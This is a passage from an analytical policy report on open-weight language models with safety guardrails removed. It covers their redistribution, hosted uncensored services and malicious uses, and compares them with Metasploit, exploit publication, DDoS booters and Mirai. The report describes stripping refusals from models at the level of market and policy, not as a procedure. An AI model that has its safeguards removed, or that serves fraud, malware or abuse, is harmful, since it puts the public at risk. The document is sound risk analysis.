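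Heretic doesn't seem to be what made stripped models useful, because applications of them took off before it appeared in November 2025. People were posting about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and the acceleration began in the middle of 2025.

Garcia and colleagues think software for running models locally was the cause. This software downloads a model and starts it with a single command, and by mid-2025 it had become reliable and popular. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention one such program, while only 14% tell the user to download a model directly from Hugging Face. A single family of stripped models is used in 30% of the applications, mainly because that program's built-in catalogue includes it. Running models locally was certainly common by then. In May 2025, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025)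 counted 320,102 services that ran on 15 programs of this general kind and were reachable from the internet. The count excludes home machines that accept no outside connections.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing. AI coding assistants also improved a lot in 2025 and make small programs much easier to write, so people may have been posting more applications of every kind. One test would be to check whether the number of applications built on ordinary open-weight models grew at the same rate. If it did, the growth has little to do with stripped models in particular.

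The applications built on stripped models weaken the case that Heretic changed much for users. When Heretic arrived, people building them already had thousands of stripped models to choose from, and most chose one that was easy to install.

The survey's count of explicitly malicious applications, 411 of 1,643 (25%), is weak evidence. A language model classified the applications in a single pass, again without a human check, using a very broad definition. The definition covers applications designed for hacking, fraud or generating malware, but also those with "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which in some sense describes every application built on a stripped model. The hacking criterion is also unclear, since a company testing its own network's defences uses programs designed for hacking.

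GPT-5 seems to have applied the label "malicious" broadly, judging by the survey's other numbers. The survey found 257 cybersecurity tools, nine malware generators and 92 programs for sexual role-play or stories. Even if GPT-5 had called all of these malicious, they would total at most 358, so at least 53 of the 411 applications it labelled malicious must have come from other groups, perhaps the chatbots. The remaining 75% of applications are all labelled "ambiguous". The researchers had no category for harmless applications, so even a novelist's writing assistant would be counted as ambiguous.

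Most of these programs also seem to have hardly any users, which limits the damage that any malicious ones can do. The 1,643 programs had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each. But the survey could also have undercounted malicious programs, because someone who builds a serious fraud tool is unlikely to post it publicly under a description that a researcher can search for.

Lin and colleagues came somewhat closer to actual use by searching three underground forums, where they found 32 listings about models without safeguards, mostly for erotic role-play, writing malicious code and help with hacking. Experienced users gave newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building their own versions of the AI tools that criminals sell. Of 188 web-based AI applications the researchers examined from public directories, 52 ran on such models. One of these, a role-play service,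 reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

This suggests that sex is the largest visible demand and crime a smaller one. The two overlap, because Lin and colleagues found that some of the role-play sexualises children. The 32 listings are few compared with the 11,598 models, though one good set of instructions on a forum can reach thousands of readers.

### Why deleting an original does little

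Most of the people who repackage stripped models for ordinary computers don't strip models themselves. Garcia and colleagues counted at least 1,011 of these redistributors and found that only 24% of the people who strip models were also redistributors.

Originals have an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies stay up under other accounts, and most people wanted those versions rather than the original. The average understates how hard it is to remove popular models, because they tend to have more copies. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged fewer than two. Deleting an obscure model might remove it entirely, but few people were looking for it. Lin and colleagues also found that 33% of the models they had identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

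Redistribution is far more concentrated than production. Most producers (61%) had published one model each, while three redistributors made 52% of all the copies. Two of the three say they belong to the same team, which alone accounts for about 40% of copies. Downloads are even more concentrated. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of downloads and 20 accounts for 85.8%. Acting against a few redistributors would do much more to make stripped models harder to find than acting against a thousand producers.

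How much further is unclear. One of the three, along with its 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. Garcia and colleagues write that these are still available as copies elsewhere, but they don't say how many they found. Several redistributors often repackage the same popular model, so losing half of all copies would make fewer than half of the models unavailable.

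Others could also take over the work. The largest redistributor runs a partly automated process and takes requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussions so far. This suggests that the job takes organisation and computing time more than rare skill. Sokhansanj mentions another redistributor, once among the most popular, who has recently been much less active, yet the supply kept growing. If the big redistributors were removed, new stripped models would probably take longer to reach ordinary users for some months.

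Closing the three accounts would also affect people who use their ordinary models. One of the accounts has published more than 26,000 models, only 6% of them stripped, so closing it would take down over 24,000 ordinary ones. Hugging Face could delete just the stripped models, if its rules allowed that and someone was willing to go through them all.

### Stripped models as a paid service

People who run a stripped model themselves are limited to what their hardware can handle. A company can remove that limit by running the model on its own servers and charging for access.

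Such services used to be rare. On 3 October 2025, Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models, and found one uncensored model among 529. Venice, an AI company with its own marketplace, now sells access to several uncensored models alongside mainstream ones such as Claude and Gemini. It paid the creator of a well-known family of stripped models to make one for it from a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. Garcia and colleagues found that hobbyists then made 73 repackaged copies of that model, so anyone with a good enough computer can run the commercial product for free. Venice also sells access to a model stripped with Heretic. Its main uncensored model costs $0.20 per million tokens of input (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), so price can hardly be a barrier.

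A good home computer can run a compressed 24-billion-parameter model, so Venice only saves its customers some trouble. The start-up Abliteration AI offers a model that almost nobody could run at home. Around the start of September 2026, it launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Z.ai had released the original, one of the strongest open-weight models, the month before. Running a stripped copy at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out. In March, *abliterated-model*, the company's page for an earlier model, listed a price of about $5 per million tokens, so a novel's worth of text costs less than a dollar.

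Hosting a stripped model removes the user's need for hardware to run it as well as the skill to modify it. But it also puts an operator back between the user and the model. The operator can check customers, refuse them and answer a court order, so a criminal who rents a stripped model is in principle easier to catch than one who downloads it.

In practice that depends on whether the operator checks. A spokesperson for Abliteration AI told Gizmodo that its models won't write about self-harm or describe child sexual abuse. Beyond that, customers mostly set the limits themselves. The company's home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, advertises software that allows, refuses or edits each request according to a policy the customer writes. This suits a bank that wants to stop its staff from misusing the tool, but it doesn't stop a customer who wants to misuse it, because that customer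 can write a permissive policy or none.

The company also keeps no record of prompts or answers unless the customer wants one, though it keeps token counts and times of use for billing. Privacy is a good reason for this, since a security firm testing a client's weaknesses wouldn't want a third party to store the details. But without those records, the company would find it hard to notice a fraudster or help the police afterwards. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks, though it is working on ways to prevent violence.

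Abliteration AI justifies its business by saying that its customers are cybersecurity defenders. Its co-founder told TechCrunch that it aims to let them "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. Some security firms agree that a model like the company's is useful, while others prefer to fine-tune an existing one themselves.

Its critics mainly worry about who else will buy. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor quoted by Gizmodo, predicted a "grey market" of companies that offer jailbroken versions of the same strong models. If he is right, a company that checks its customers carefully will lose some of them to one that doesn't. No US federal rule currently requires such checks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies are selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. A government could regulate hosting companies more easily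 than it could recall a downloaded file, because they have addresses, bank accounts and expensive hardware.

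## Metasploit and published exploit code

Free tools for attacking computers appeared about thirty years before Heretic, and critics gave much the same warning about them, that a bored teenager would soon be able to do what had once taken an expert. Researchers have since tried to measure what happened, with mixed results.

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw in a program, for example to make a web server run an attacker's commands. Writing one usually requires a close understanding of the flawed program, but running a finished one may require very little. Security professionals call people who run others' exploits without understanding them "script kiddies".

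### SATAN and the dispute over its release

In the early 1990s, little had been written about how intruders got into computers. Dan Farmer, an American programmer, had seen reports of real break-ins while working at CERT, a centre that helps victims of internet attacks. He then moved to Sun Microsystems, where he wrote down every method he could think of and tried them on the company's machines. He told Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Dan Farmer*, that he had broken, with permission, into the workstations of the chief executive and 49 of the 50 vice-presidents.

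In April 1995 Farmer and a Dutch programmer, Wietse Venema, released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. It looked for weaknesses but didn't break into anything. According to Fisher's *A Look at SATAN*, it moved through a section of the internet, probed each machine that responded and reported the weaknesses to its user. It also explained how to fix them.

All of these flaws were already public. But Brown (1995) reported in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* that the information was hard to find and collate, and that in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to look. With SATAN, an intruder no longer needed to know which flaws existed or which machines had them, but still needed to know how to exploit them.

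Brown reported that one industry newspaper compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer's employer at the time, Silicon Graphics, told him he could give the program only to its customers, turn it into a company product, drop it or leave, and he left. He argued that most people would use the information well, and that people should be able to make informed choices about their own security.

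SATAN's release was at least gradual. According to the schedule in Sun Managers' *Summary*, a digest from a mailing list for system administrators, selected experts were to get the program in February and major sites in March, before the public got it in April. The CERT Coordination Center examined a test version and published an advisory about it. SATAN also ran only on Unix, which was rare outside universities and large companies, so most teenagers couldn't have used it at home.

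Farmer said in 2014 that the internet had survived and that the comparison with rifles had turned out wrong. He is not a neutral judge, and survival is a low standard. CERT Coordination Center's *Overview of Attack Trends* says that widespread scanning for victims had been common since 1997, two years after SATAN's release. SATAN may have contributed, but so may the growth of the internet and other scanners. Administrators also adopted SATAN to check their own networks, and O'Reilly, a technical publisher, published a handbook to help them.

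### Choosing an attack from a menu

Metasploit, released at the end of 2003, automated the step that SATAN had left to the user. It is a free collection of ready-made exploits in a common format. The user chooses an exploit that fits the target's software and combines it with a payload, the code that runs on the target once the exploit works. Because the two parts are separate, someone who writes a new exploit can reuse existing payloads, and a user can combine an exploit with a payload without writing either.

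Commercial products similar to Metasploit already existed for people who could afford them. *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, 2007) quotes a survey of popular security tools, which concluded that Metasploit "simply brought this capability to the masses". Metasploit therefore saved some users money and saved others the work of learning to write exploits.

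The same survey ranked Metasploit fifth among all security tools, and no other new tool made the top 15. Many of its users were presumably defenders. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their networks and report what worked, and a tester with a library of finished exploits can check far more in a week than one who has to write each exploit. A scanner may also raise false alarms, and running the exploit settles whether an intruder could get in. Running it again after a repair shows whether the repair worked.

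### Do such tools multiply attacks?

Lipson (2002), in the CERT report *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks*, made the usual argument that skilled attackers build toolkits which novices can then use with a click of the mouse. One of his charts shows attacks becoming more sophisticated between 1980 and 2000 while the average intruder's knowledge declines. A second chart follows a single flaw. A skilled attacker discovers it and compromises a few systems, incidents peak once exploit tools are widespread, and patches eventually reduce their number.

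The story is plausible, but neither chart has units on its vertical axis, so they illustrate the claim without providing evidence for it. Lipson does report that CERT handled 6 incidents in 1988 and 52,658 in 2001. But the internet grew enormously over those years, and CERT only opened in December 1988, so the figures can't show how much of the increase came from better tools.

Attackers' skill is also difficult to judge from reports of their attacks. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is described as sophisticated, even when it is quite ordinary, because the people involved have incentives to describe it that way. A company that has lost its customers' data, for example, would presumably rather blame a skilled intruder than an old flaw it forgot to fix. If people with ordinary tools carried out many of these supposedly expert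 attacks, the skill barrier was lower than the public believed, perhaps well before any particular tool came out.

### Metasploit's traces on decoy computers

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier wanted to measure how much internet attack traffic came from script kiddies. Traffic doesn't show who sent it, so they looked for traces of Metasploit, the tool they assumed most script kiddies would use.

Their data came from honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. The Leurré.com project had run them for almost four years at about 50 sites in 30 countries, with each site imitating three machines. The project had grouped the attacking addresses by behavior into about 150,000 clusters, so addresses in the same cluster were probably running the same tool.

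The researchers ran Metasploit's exploits against a laboratory copy of the decoys and recorded the traffic. About 19,000 clusters resembled one of the roughly 4,000 recordings. Many of these were probably false matches, since other tools can target the same service in a similar way. The researchers therefore kept only clusters whose timing fitted Metasploit's releases. About 700 had their busiest day within five days of the first release of the exploit they resembled. Another 1,300 or so fitted a later release of Metasploit, and 80 more first appeared within two days of some release.

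That leaves about 2,080 clusters, or 1.4% of the total. The share of attacks may differ, because some clusters are much bigger than others, but Ramirez-Silva and Dacier also describe the number of attacks as fairly small. If all 19,000 matches had been genuine, the share of clusters would have been about 13%.

The researchers found that attacks surged around the day an exploit was released and ended within a day or two. Some exploits were in use before their official publication. The researchers had expected to find beginners, with a few people noticing each new exploit and telling others, so that attacks would build to a peak and then decline over several days or weeks. They concluded instead that the users were a limited number of well-organised people who watched for new releases and probably controlled networks of hijacked computers, with which they could try each exploit on the whole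 internet at once.

This is decent evidence that skilled people used Metasploit heavily, but much weaker evidence that beginners didn't. The main tests discarded any cluster that peaked more than five days from a release, which would usually have excluded a beginner who found an exploit three months after it came out. The decoys mainly recorded people who scanned large parts of the internet, so they would have missed a student who attacked only his school's server. The researchers also point out that Metasploit's graphical interface, which beginners would probably have preferred, made it hard to attack many machines at once.

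Still, Metasploit's clearest users seem to have been professionals, even though the tool is associated with script kiddies. As with Heretic, automation was useful to experts too.

### The thirtyfold difference

A later and much larger analysis supports the view that published exploits increase attacks. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the research firm Cyentia Institute to study nearly 60,000 software flaws made public between 2017 and 2020. Some of the attack data came from Fortinet, whose security devices record attacks on the networks they protect.

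Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* covers flaws with and without published exploit code, which includes simple demonstrations as well as working attacks. Code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, 3.7% had recorded attacks, and 1.3% had both. So 20% of the flaws with published code had recorded attacks, compared with about 2.6% of the others. But almost two-thirds of the flaws with recorded attacks had no known published code.

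Among the flaws that attackers used, those with published code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, spread over six times as many organisations. Some flaws are easy to exploit by hand, which raises the figures for flaws without code, so the analysts repeated the comparison for flaws that let an attacker run programs on a remote machine. The difference for those flaws was nearly thirtyfold.

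Kenna Security considered this compelling evidence that publishing exploits helps attackers more than defenders. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a summary of the same report, says more cautiously that published code "correlates with" the thirtyfold increase.

The caution is justified, because some flaws are more attractive than others to both researchers and criminals. If a flaw gives control of a program that millions of companies use, researchers will want to demonstrate it and criminals will want to exploit it. Criminals would attack it far more often than a flaw in an obscure program even if nobody published any code. Attacks can also lead to publication, since researchers have more reason to publish a demonstration of a flaw that criminals are already using.

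Published code also makes attacks easier to detect. Security companies can use it to write a signature, a pattern by which their products recognise an attack. Suppose attackers use two flaws 1,000 times each, and sensors catch 900 attacks on the flaw with published code and 300 on the other. The data would show three times as many attacks on the first flaw, even though attackers used both equally. Kenna Security acknowledged in *Responsible Exposure?*, which announced an earlier report in the series, that publication might speed up detection rather than the attacks themselves.

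The later report tested and rejected this idea, because signatures appeared sooner when the patch came out before the exploit code. But that test compares code released early with code released late, so it can't show how many attacks the sensors miss when nobody publishes code, which is what matters for the thirtyfold figure. Still, detection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even if the sensors caught every attack on flaws with published code, they would have to miss about 97% of attacks on the others to account for the full difference.

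Comparing attacks on the same flaw before and after exploit code is published avoids part of the problem, since a flaw's attractiveness to attackers changes less over time than it differs from flaw to flaw. The first report in the series, also from Kenna Security, found that detected attacks increased fivefold when exploit code came out. But half of all exploits appear within two weeks of the flaw becoming public, when attackers are already paying attention to it and new detection signatures are likely arriving. Publishing code probably does increase attacks, but by much less than thirtyfold.

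Differences between software makers fit this more modest view. Kenna Security calls the relationship between published code and attacks "fairly loose" when software makers are compared. Apple's products had one of the highest shares of flaws with published code, but Adobe's were by far the most likely to be attacked.

### The work-averse attacker

Attackers ignore most exploits. *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, explains this by the work needed to develop a new attack. It models a mass attacker, who goes after any vulnerable machine rather than a particular victim. Developing a working attack on a new flaw takes a lot of work, and the amount is the same whether the attack reaches ten machines or a million. Continuing to use an old attack takes almost no work, so the attacker keeps using it as long as enough victims remain.

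The number of victims shrinks as people install patches and antivirus updates. In the model, a fixed fraction of the remaining machines drops out in each period, so the number falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A new exploit is worth developing only if the extra machines it reaches will bring in more than it costs. In symbols, this requires

C < rM / (λ + δ)

where C is the cost of the exploit, M is the number of machines that only the new exploit can reach, and r is the yearly income from each. The rate at which patches and antivirus updates remove victims is λ, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts later income. (Allodi and colleagues print the condition with an extra δ on the right-hand side. This looks like a slip, because their own profit formula gives the condition without it.)

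Suppose a new exploit would reach 100,000 machines that the attacker's old exploits don't, each worth $1 a year, with λ at 0.9 and δ at 0.1. The exploit is then worth $100,000. An attacker who could produce it for $20,000 will do so, but one who would have to spend $120,000 won't. If the old exploits already reached all but 5,000 of those machines, the new one would be worth only $5,000, and even $20,000 would be too much to spend.

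The model implies that mass attackers will usually have one exploit for each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and wait more than 100 days before replacing an exploit. Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on up to three years of attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security products. For pairs of attacks on the same computer, they checked whether the second used the same flaw as the first, a flaw in a different version of the program, or another flaw in the same version.

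Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind for all four types of software. An attack on a new flaw became more likely than another attack on the old one only after more than two years. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

The researchers predicted that the rarest kind of attack would be one on a second flaw in a version that the attacker could already exploit, because it adds work without adding victims. This held for browser plug-ins, while the results for servers were too close to call. The order was reversed for Internet Explorer, but only because of a single pair of flaws. The published exploit for one was essentially a rearrangement of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no work to make. When the researchers removed that pair, Internet Explorer fitted the prediction too.

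The data establish that old exploits remain in use for a long time, but they support the economic explanation less firmly. Symantec's products can only record attacks they recognise, and they recognise old exploits better than new ones, which makes attackers look slower to adopt new exploits than they are. A worm can also keep attacking an old flaw for years after its author has lost interest, without anyone weighing up costs. The researchers couldn't observe attackers' income, and their statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

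### When a tool cuts the fixed cost

In the model, making exploits cheaper can matter a great deal or not at all. In the example, a tool that cuts the cost of a new exploit from $120,000 to $20,000 leads to attacks on 100,000 more machines. If old exploits already reach all but 5,000 of those machines, the same cut changes nothing, because the remaining 5,000 are worth less than $20,000 to the attacker. Attackers will add exploits that bring them hardly any new victims only when the cost is close to zero, as apparently happened with Internet Explorer.

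Once Metasploit includes an exploit, someone who already controls thousands of hijacked machines can try it with almost no effort and has no reason to wait. This may be why the decoy computers recorded such sudden bursts. A company that has just learned of the flaw may need weeks to fix it.

Allodi and colleagues model an established attacker. Because their data can't identify individual attackers, it can't show whether cheaper exploits bring in newcomers, which is the main worry about script kiddies and beginners using Heretic. The same reasoning does apply to newcomers in principle, since someone with no exploits has to pay for the first one before earning anything, and a free tool removes most of that expense. But a newcomer also has to make money from access to other people's computers, and Metasploit doesn't do that.

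A stripped model that already works well enough is the equivalent of an old exploit. A fraudster who has one has little reason to strip another, however easy Heretic makes it, unless the new model is much better at writing scams.

### Patching a flaw and recalling a model

Nobody can recall a published exploit or a published model, because copies remain on other people's computers. But the maker of the flawed program can release a patch, and the exploit stops working on every machine that installs the patch. In the example above, patches and antivirus updates reduce the value of the new exploit from $1 million to $100,000.

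Patching is often slow. Kenna Security found that organisations fixed half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP software. Even in Google and Microsoft products, fixing three-quarters of the flaws took five to six months. Attackers can make a living from the machines that remain unpatched, which is why old exploits stay useful for so long. The number of unpatched machines keeps falling, though, and automatic updates make it fall faster.

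The developer of an open-weight model can also release a new version with stronger guardrails, but existing copies of the old one don't change. A software patch protects the person who installs it, so that person has a reason to install it. Whoever has the old model file likewise decides whether to switch to the safer version, but somebody who wants a model for fraud will keep the one that complies.

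Defenders can repair some of the things that a stripped model helps to attack. If the model finds a flaw in a program, the program's maker can fix the flaw, and email providers can get better at filtering the scams the model writes. There is no comparable repair for a person whom a model has encouraged to commit violence. Stripped models become outdated as better ones appear, but one that writes convincing scam letters today will write them just as well in ten years if somebody has kept the file and a computer that can run it.

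## Denial-of-service attacks sold as a service

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with so much traffic that ordinary users can't get through. A booter, also called a stresser, is a website that sells such attacks. The customer opens an account, pays and names a target, and the operator's machines send the traffic. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical price of $10 to $20 for a month of attacks strong enough to disrupt a home connection or an unprotected website. Running a booter or buying an attack from one is illegal in most countries.

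A Metasploit user still has to pick an exploit and run it, while a booter's customer only has to pay. Booters are therefore a good test of what happens when a skill barrier almost disappears. The evidence on whether police can do anything about booters is also unusually good, because researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre have tracked attacks through several rounds of closures.

### What the seller does for the buyer

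Many booter attacks work by reflection. The operator's server sends small requests to badly configured machines and forges the victim's address as the sender. The machines then send their much larger replies to the victim. Someone attacking without a booter would need to find such machines, rent servers that allow forged addresses, write or adapt the software and replace whatever stopped working. The booter's operator does all of this and also runs the website, takes payments and answers complaints.

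In slides for a talk on their paper, Collier and colleagues describe the people who manage a booter's servers as having mid-level administrative skills and doing tedious, low-status work. The booter's customers are paying to have someone else do that tedious work as much as for that person's knowledge.

Selling attacks doesn't necessarily take much skill either. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes small booters that automatically pass their customers' orders to larger ones, so the owner of a small booter needs little more than a website. Many operators started out as customers.

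### Who bought attacks, and how many

Many customers were young people with a grudge from an online game. Professional Security, a trade magazine, describes gamers using booters to retaliate against other players, and Vu and colleagues mention teenagers who disrupted their schools' online exams. Consistent with this, research cited by Collier and colleagues found that 89% of American victims and 98% of British victims were home users.

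Court cases also involve mostly young men. A British court gave a 19-year-old two years in custody for running a booter called Titaniumstresser, which customers reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks. He launched 594 attacks himself. But police may catch young and careless people more easily, so court cases are weak evidence about the typical customer. A leaked database from another booter, vDOS, listed tens of thousands of users and more than 150,000 attacks, or a few per user.

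Web traffic gives better evidence that customers lacked skill. When police seized a large group of booters in December 2022, they redirected visitors to a page where Vu and colleagues logged the traffic. Only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, a network designed for anonymity. By comparison, more than 60% of transactions in a market for laundering cryptocurrency went through anonymous connections. Careful customers may have stayed away from the seized sites, and some visitors were probably only curious. Still, most people who wanted to use an illegal service apparently did nothing to hide their address.

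Webstresser, the largest booter of its day, had over 136,000 registered users when police closed it in April 2018, according to Kelly's *DDoS Marketplace Shut Down After Europol Operation*. Europol linked it to more than four million attacks (Sophos, 2018).

To follow the whole market, Collier and colleagues used honeypots that imitate the badly configured machines. In their statistical model, attacks grew by about 1% a week, or roughly fourfold between June 2016 and April 2019. The honeypots are better at measuring trends than totals, because they caught only a third of the reflection attacks in Webstresser's partial logs.

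Most of this growth came from one type of reflection that amplifies traffic unusually well. Booters were already easy to use in 2014, so low skill requirements alone can't explain the growth. Customers didn't have to understand the new method, and at most had to pick it from a menu. A booter's operator can give improvements to every customer at once, whereas each user of a free tool has to install them.

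### Mirai and its copies

Mirai was a free tool for the same kind of attack. It created a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one person's control, by trying common factory-set passwords on home routers, security cameras and video recorders. In September 2016 it hit the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with one of the largest attacks on record. On 30 September the source code appeared on HackForums, a large forum popular with amateur hackers. Collier and colleagues write that Mirai's author apparently released it because they feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy.

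Copies of Mirai soon did more damage than the original. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, although they couldn't tell how many people ran them. Three weeks after the release, one copy attacked Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, and caused outages at Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix. Another attacked a Liberian telecoms company. A variant that could also break into routers through a software flaw caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom in November. In total, the researchers counted over 15,000 attacks in the five months to February 2017.

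The release seems to have increased the number of operators faster than the number of infected devices. The copies competed for the same poorly protected machines and removed one another's infections. The total mostly stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 devices until the new router attack briefly pushed it to 600,000. People who only copied Mirai could therefore do serious damage, but they could not infect many more devices until someone added a new method.

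In 2018 an American court gave three men probation and community service for writing and using Mirai, but anyone could still download the code. In the same year, Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet* described inexperienced hackers who made small changes to the code, built their own botnets and in some cases rented them out. Joven (2018), in *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath*, counted 13,281 pieces of malware for connected devices in 2016 and 80,853 in 2018, with Mirai's share rising from about 3% to 31%. These are counts of files, though, and one operator can produce many of them.

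Mirai's users needed more skill than a booter's customers because they had to set up control servers, infect devices and keep rivals from taking over those devices. This supports the idea that a service can lower the skill barrier further than a free tool. The difference between 33 groups of Mirai servers and 136,000 accounts at one booter is consistent with this, although many of those accounts may never have bought anything and one botnet can serve many renters.

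A tool that more people can use doesn't necessarily do more damage per attack. A booter attack typically lasts five to ten minutes and is often too weak to take down a major site. Far fewer people operated Mirai, but one of them disrupted some of the world's most popular websites.

### What the takedowns achieved

The table lists the main closures and the falls in attacks that followed. The last column multiplies the size of each fall by its length to give the total reduction, measured in weeks' worth of normal attacks.

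| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police close Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 13–43% | up to about 6 weeks | 0.8–2.6 |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | no clear fall | – | – |

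The figures up to 2018 come from Collier and colleagues, and the later ones from Vu and colleagues, who say attacks fell by 20–40% in December 2022. The slightly wider range in the table comes from their four statistical models, one for each data source. Vu and colleagues also say that attacks recovered about six weeks after the 2018 seizures, but Collier and colleagues give ten weeks.

Even the most successful police action therefore prevented only about three weeks' worth of attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) separately studied the 2018 seizures using traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction.

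Booters recovered quickly because an operator who loses a domain can point a new one at the same servers. After the 2018 seizures, one booter switched to a domain it already owned, and within three days that domain was among the million most popular on the internet, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020). Of the 48 booters that police shut down in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Police shut down 11 the following May, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back, with a median delay of 42 hours.

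The closures hurt individual businesses. Nearly half of the booters seized in December 2022 never returned, and those that did attracted 80–90% fewer visits than before. But the two largest, which claimed over half of all attacks, survived both rounds, and new small booters made up for those that closed.

### How much of the fall police caused

Even these modest effects may be overstated. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend, then matched them to events in the news. A dozen events, such as arrests and sentencings, fell within the 34 months they modelled, so a dip had a fair chance of following one by coincidence. The deepest dip, 40% over eight weeks, came around the sentencing of one of Mirai's creators. They don't attribute the dip to the sentencing, because the effect varied a lot between countries and other things were happening at the time.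 The HackForums figure has a similar problem, since police had arrested the operators of vDOS seven weeks before the forum closed its booter section.

The effect of the December 2022 seizures is hard to judge because attacks may fall at Christmas anyway. In one of the honeypot networks they used, Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 39% after the seizures, but also by 37% at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. In data from the security company NETSCOUT, attacks of the type booters usually sell fell by 16% in 2022 and 18% in 2021. A second honeypot network recorded a 43% fall in 2022 and none in 2021, so the seizures probably had some effect, but Vu and colleagues are right to treat their estimates as an upper bound.

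Differences between countries are more convincing. After the Webstresser closure, attacks fell in most countries but more than doubled in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. Collier and colleagues think this was revenge, and it's hard to see why else attacks on the Dutch would have risen in those weeks.

### Acting on customers and payments

A service has to attract customers and collect their money, so the authorities can target its advertising and payments as well as its web address. Closing the HackForums section, where people compared booters and found one that worked, was followed by the longest fall in the table, even though it involved no seizures. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite, though vDOS probably remained profitable.

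Advertising may have been the cheapest method. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped increasing, while attacks on American targets kept rising. A few months after the campaign ended, attacks on British targets began to increase again. Vu and colleagues put the campaign's cost at a few thousand pounds. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results, so the British success may have been partly luck.

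These methods probably worked because the customers were beginners. Someone who doesn't know where else to look, has never used Bitcoin and thinks the attacks are legal is fairly easy to deter, but the same methods would hardly affect a skilled attacker.

In April 2026, authorities in 21 countries took down 53 domains and sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). They drew on seized databases covering over three million accounts. No such database exists for people who download a free tool and run it themselves. The number of warnings also doesn't show how many recipients stopped using the services.

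The market has survived all of this. At the time of the April operation, American officials admitted that booters "have continued to proliferate", according to The Record. In September 2026 the Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which had already lost a domain in 2022. *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) reported that customers had used it for hundreds of thousands of attacks.

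Closing a site often leaves its operator free to open another. By its own count, the U.S. Justice Department has seized more than 100 domains but charged only 12 people in eight years (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). Polish police arrested four administrators, several of whom had run sites that American authorities had previously seized, according to the department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*.

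A service is therefore easier to act against than a free tool, but the effect of one round of action lasts only weeks. The difference is also smaller than it appears, because Mirai, though free, required control servers and other people's devices, and defenders could act against both. Deutsche Telekom patched its routers, and the number of infected devices worldwide had dropped to about 100,000 by February 2017, possibly because some internet providers intervened. By contrast, a person who runs a stripped model at home doesn't need anyone else's machines.

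Vu and colleagues argue that it would be a significant win if denial-of-service attacks again came only from skilled individuals. This is at least possible with booters, because customers don't learn the seller's skills. If a customer's booter closes for good and he can't find another, he is as unable to launch an attack as he was before he signed up.

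## Image models adapted to make sexual deepfakes

By the time Heretic came out, people had been modifying open-weight AI models with simple tools for about three years. They adapted image models to produce pictures of particular people, and some used the adapted models to make sexual deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. This is probably the closest precedent for language models with their guardrails removed, because ordinary people modified the models and then needed hardly any further effort to cause harm.

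### How users adapt an image model

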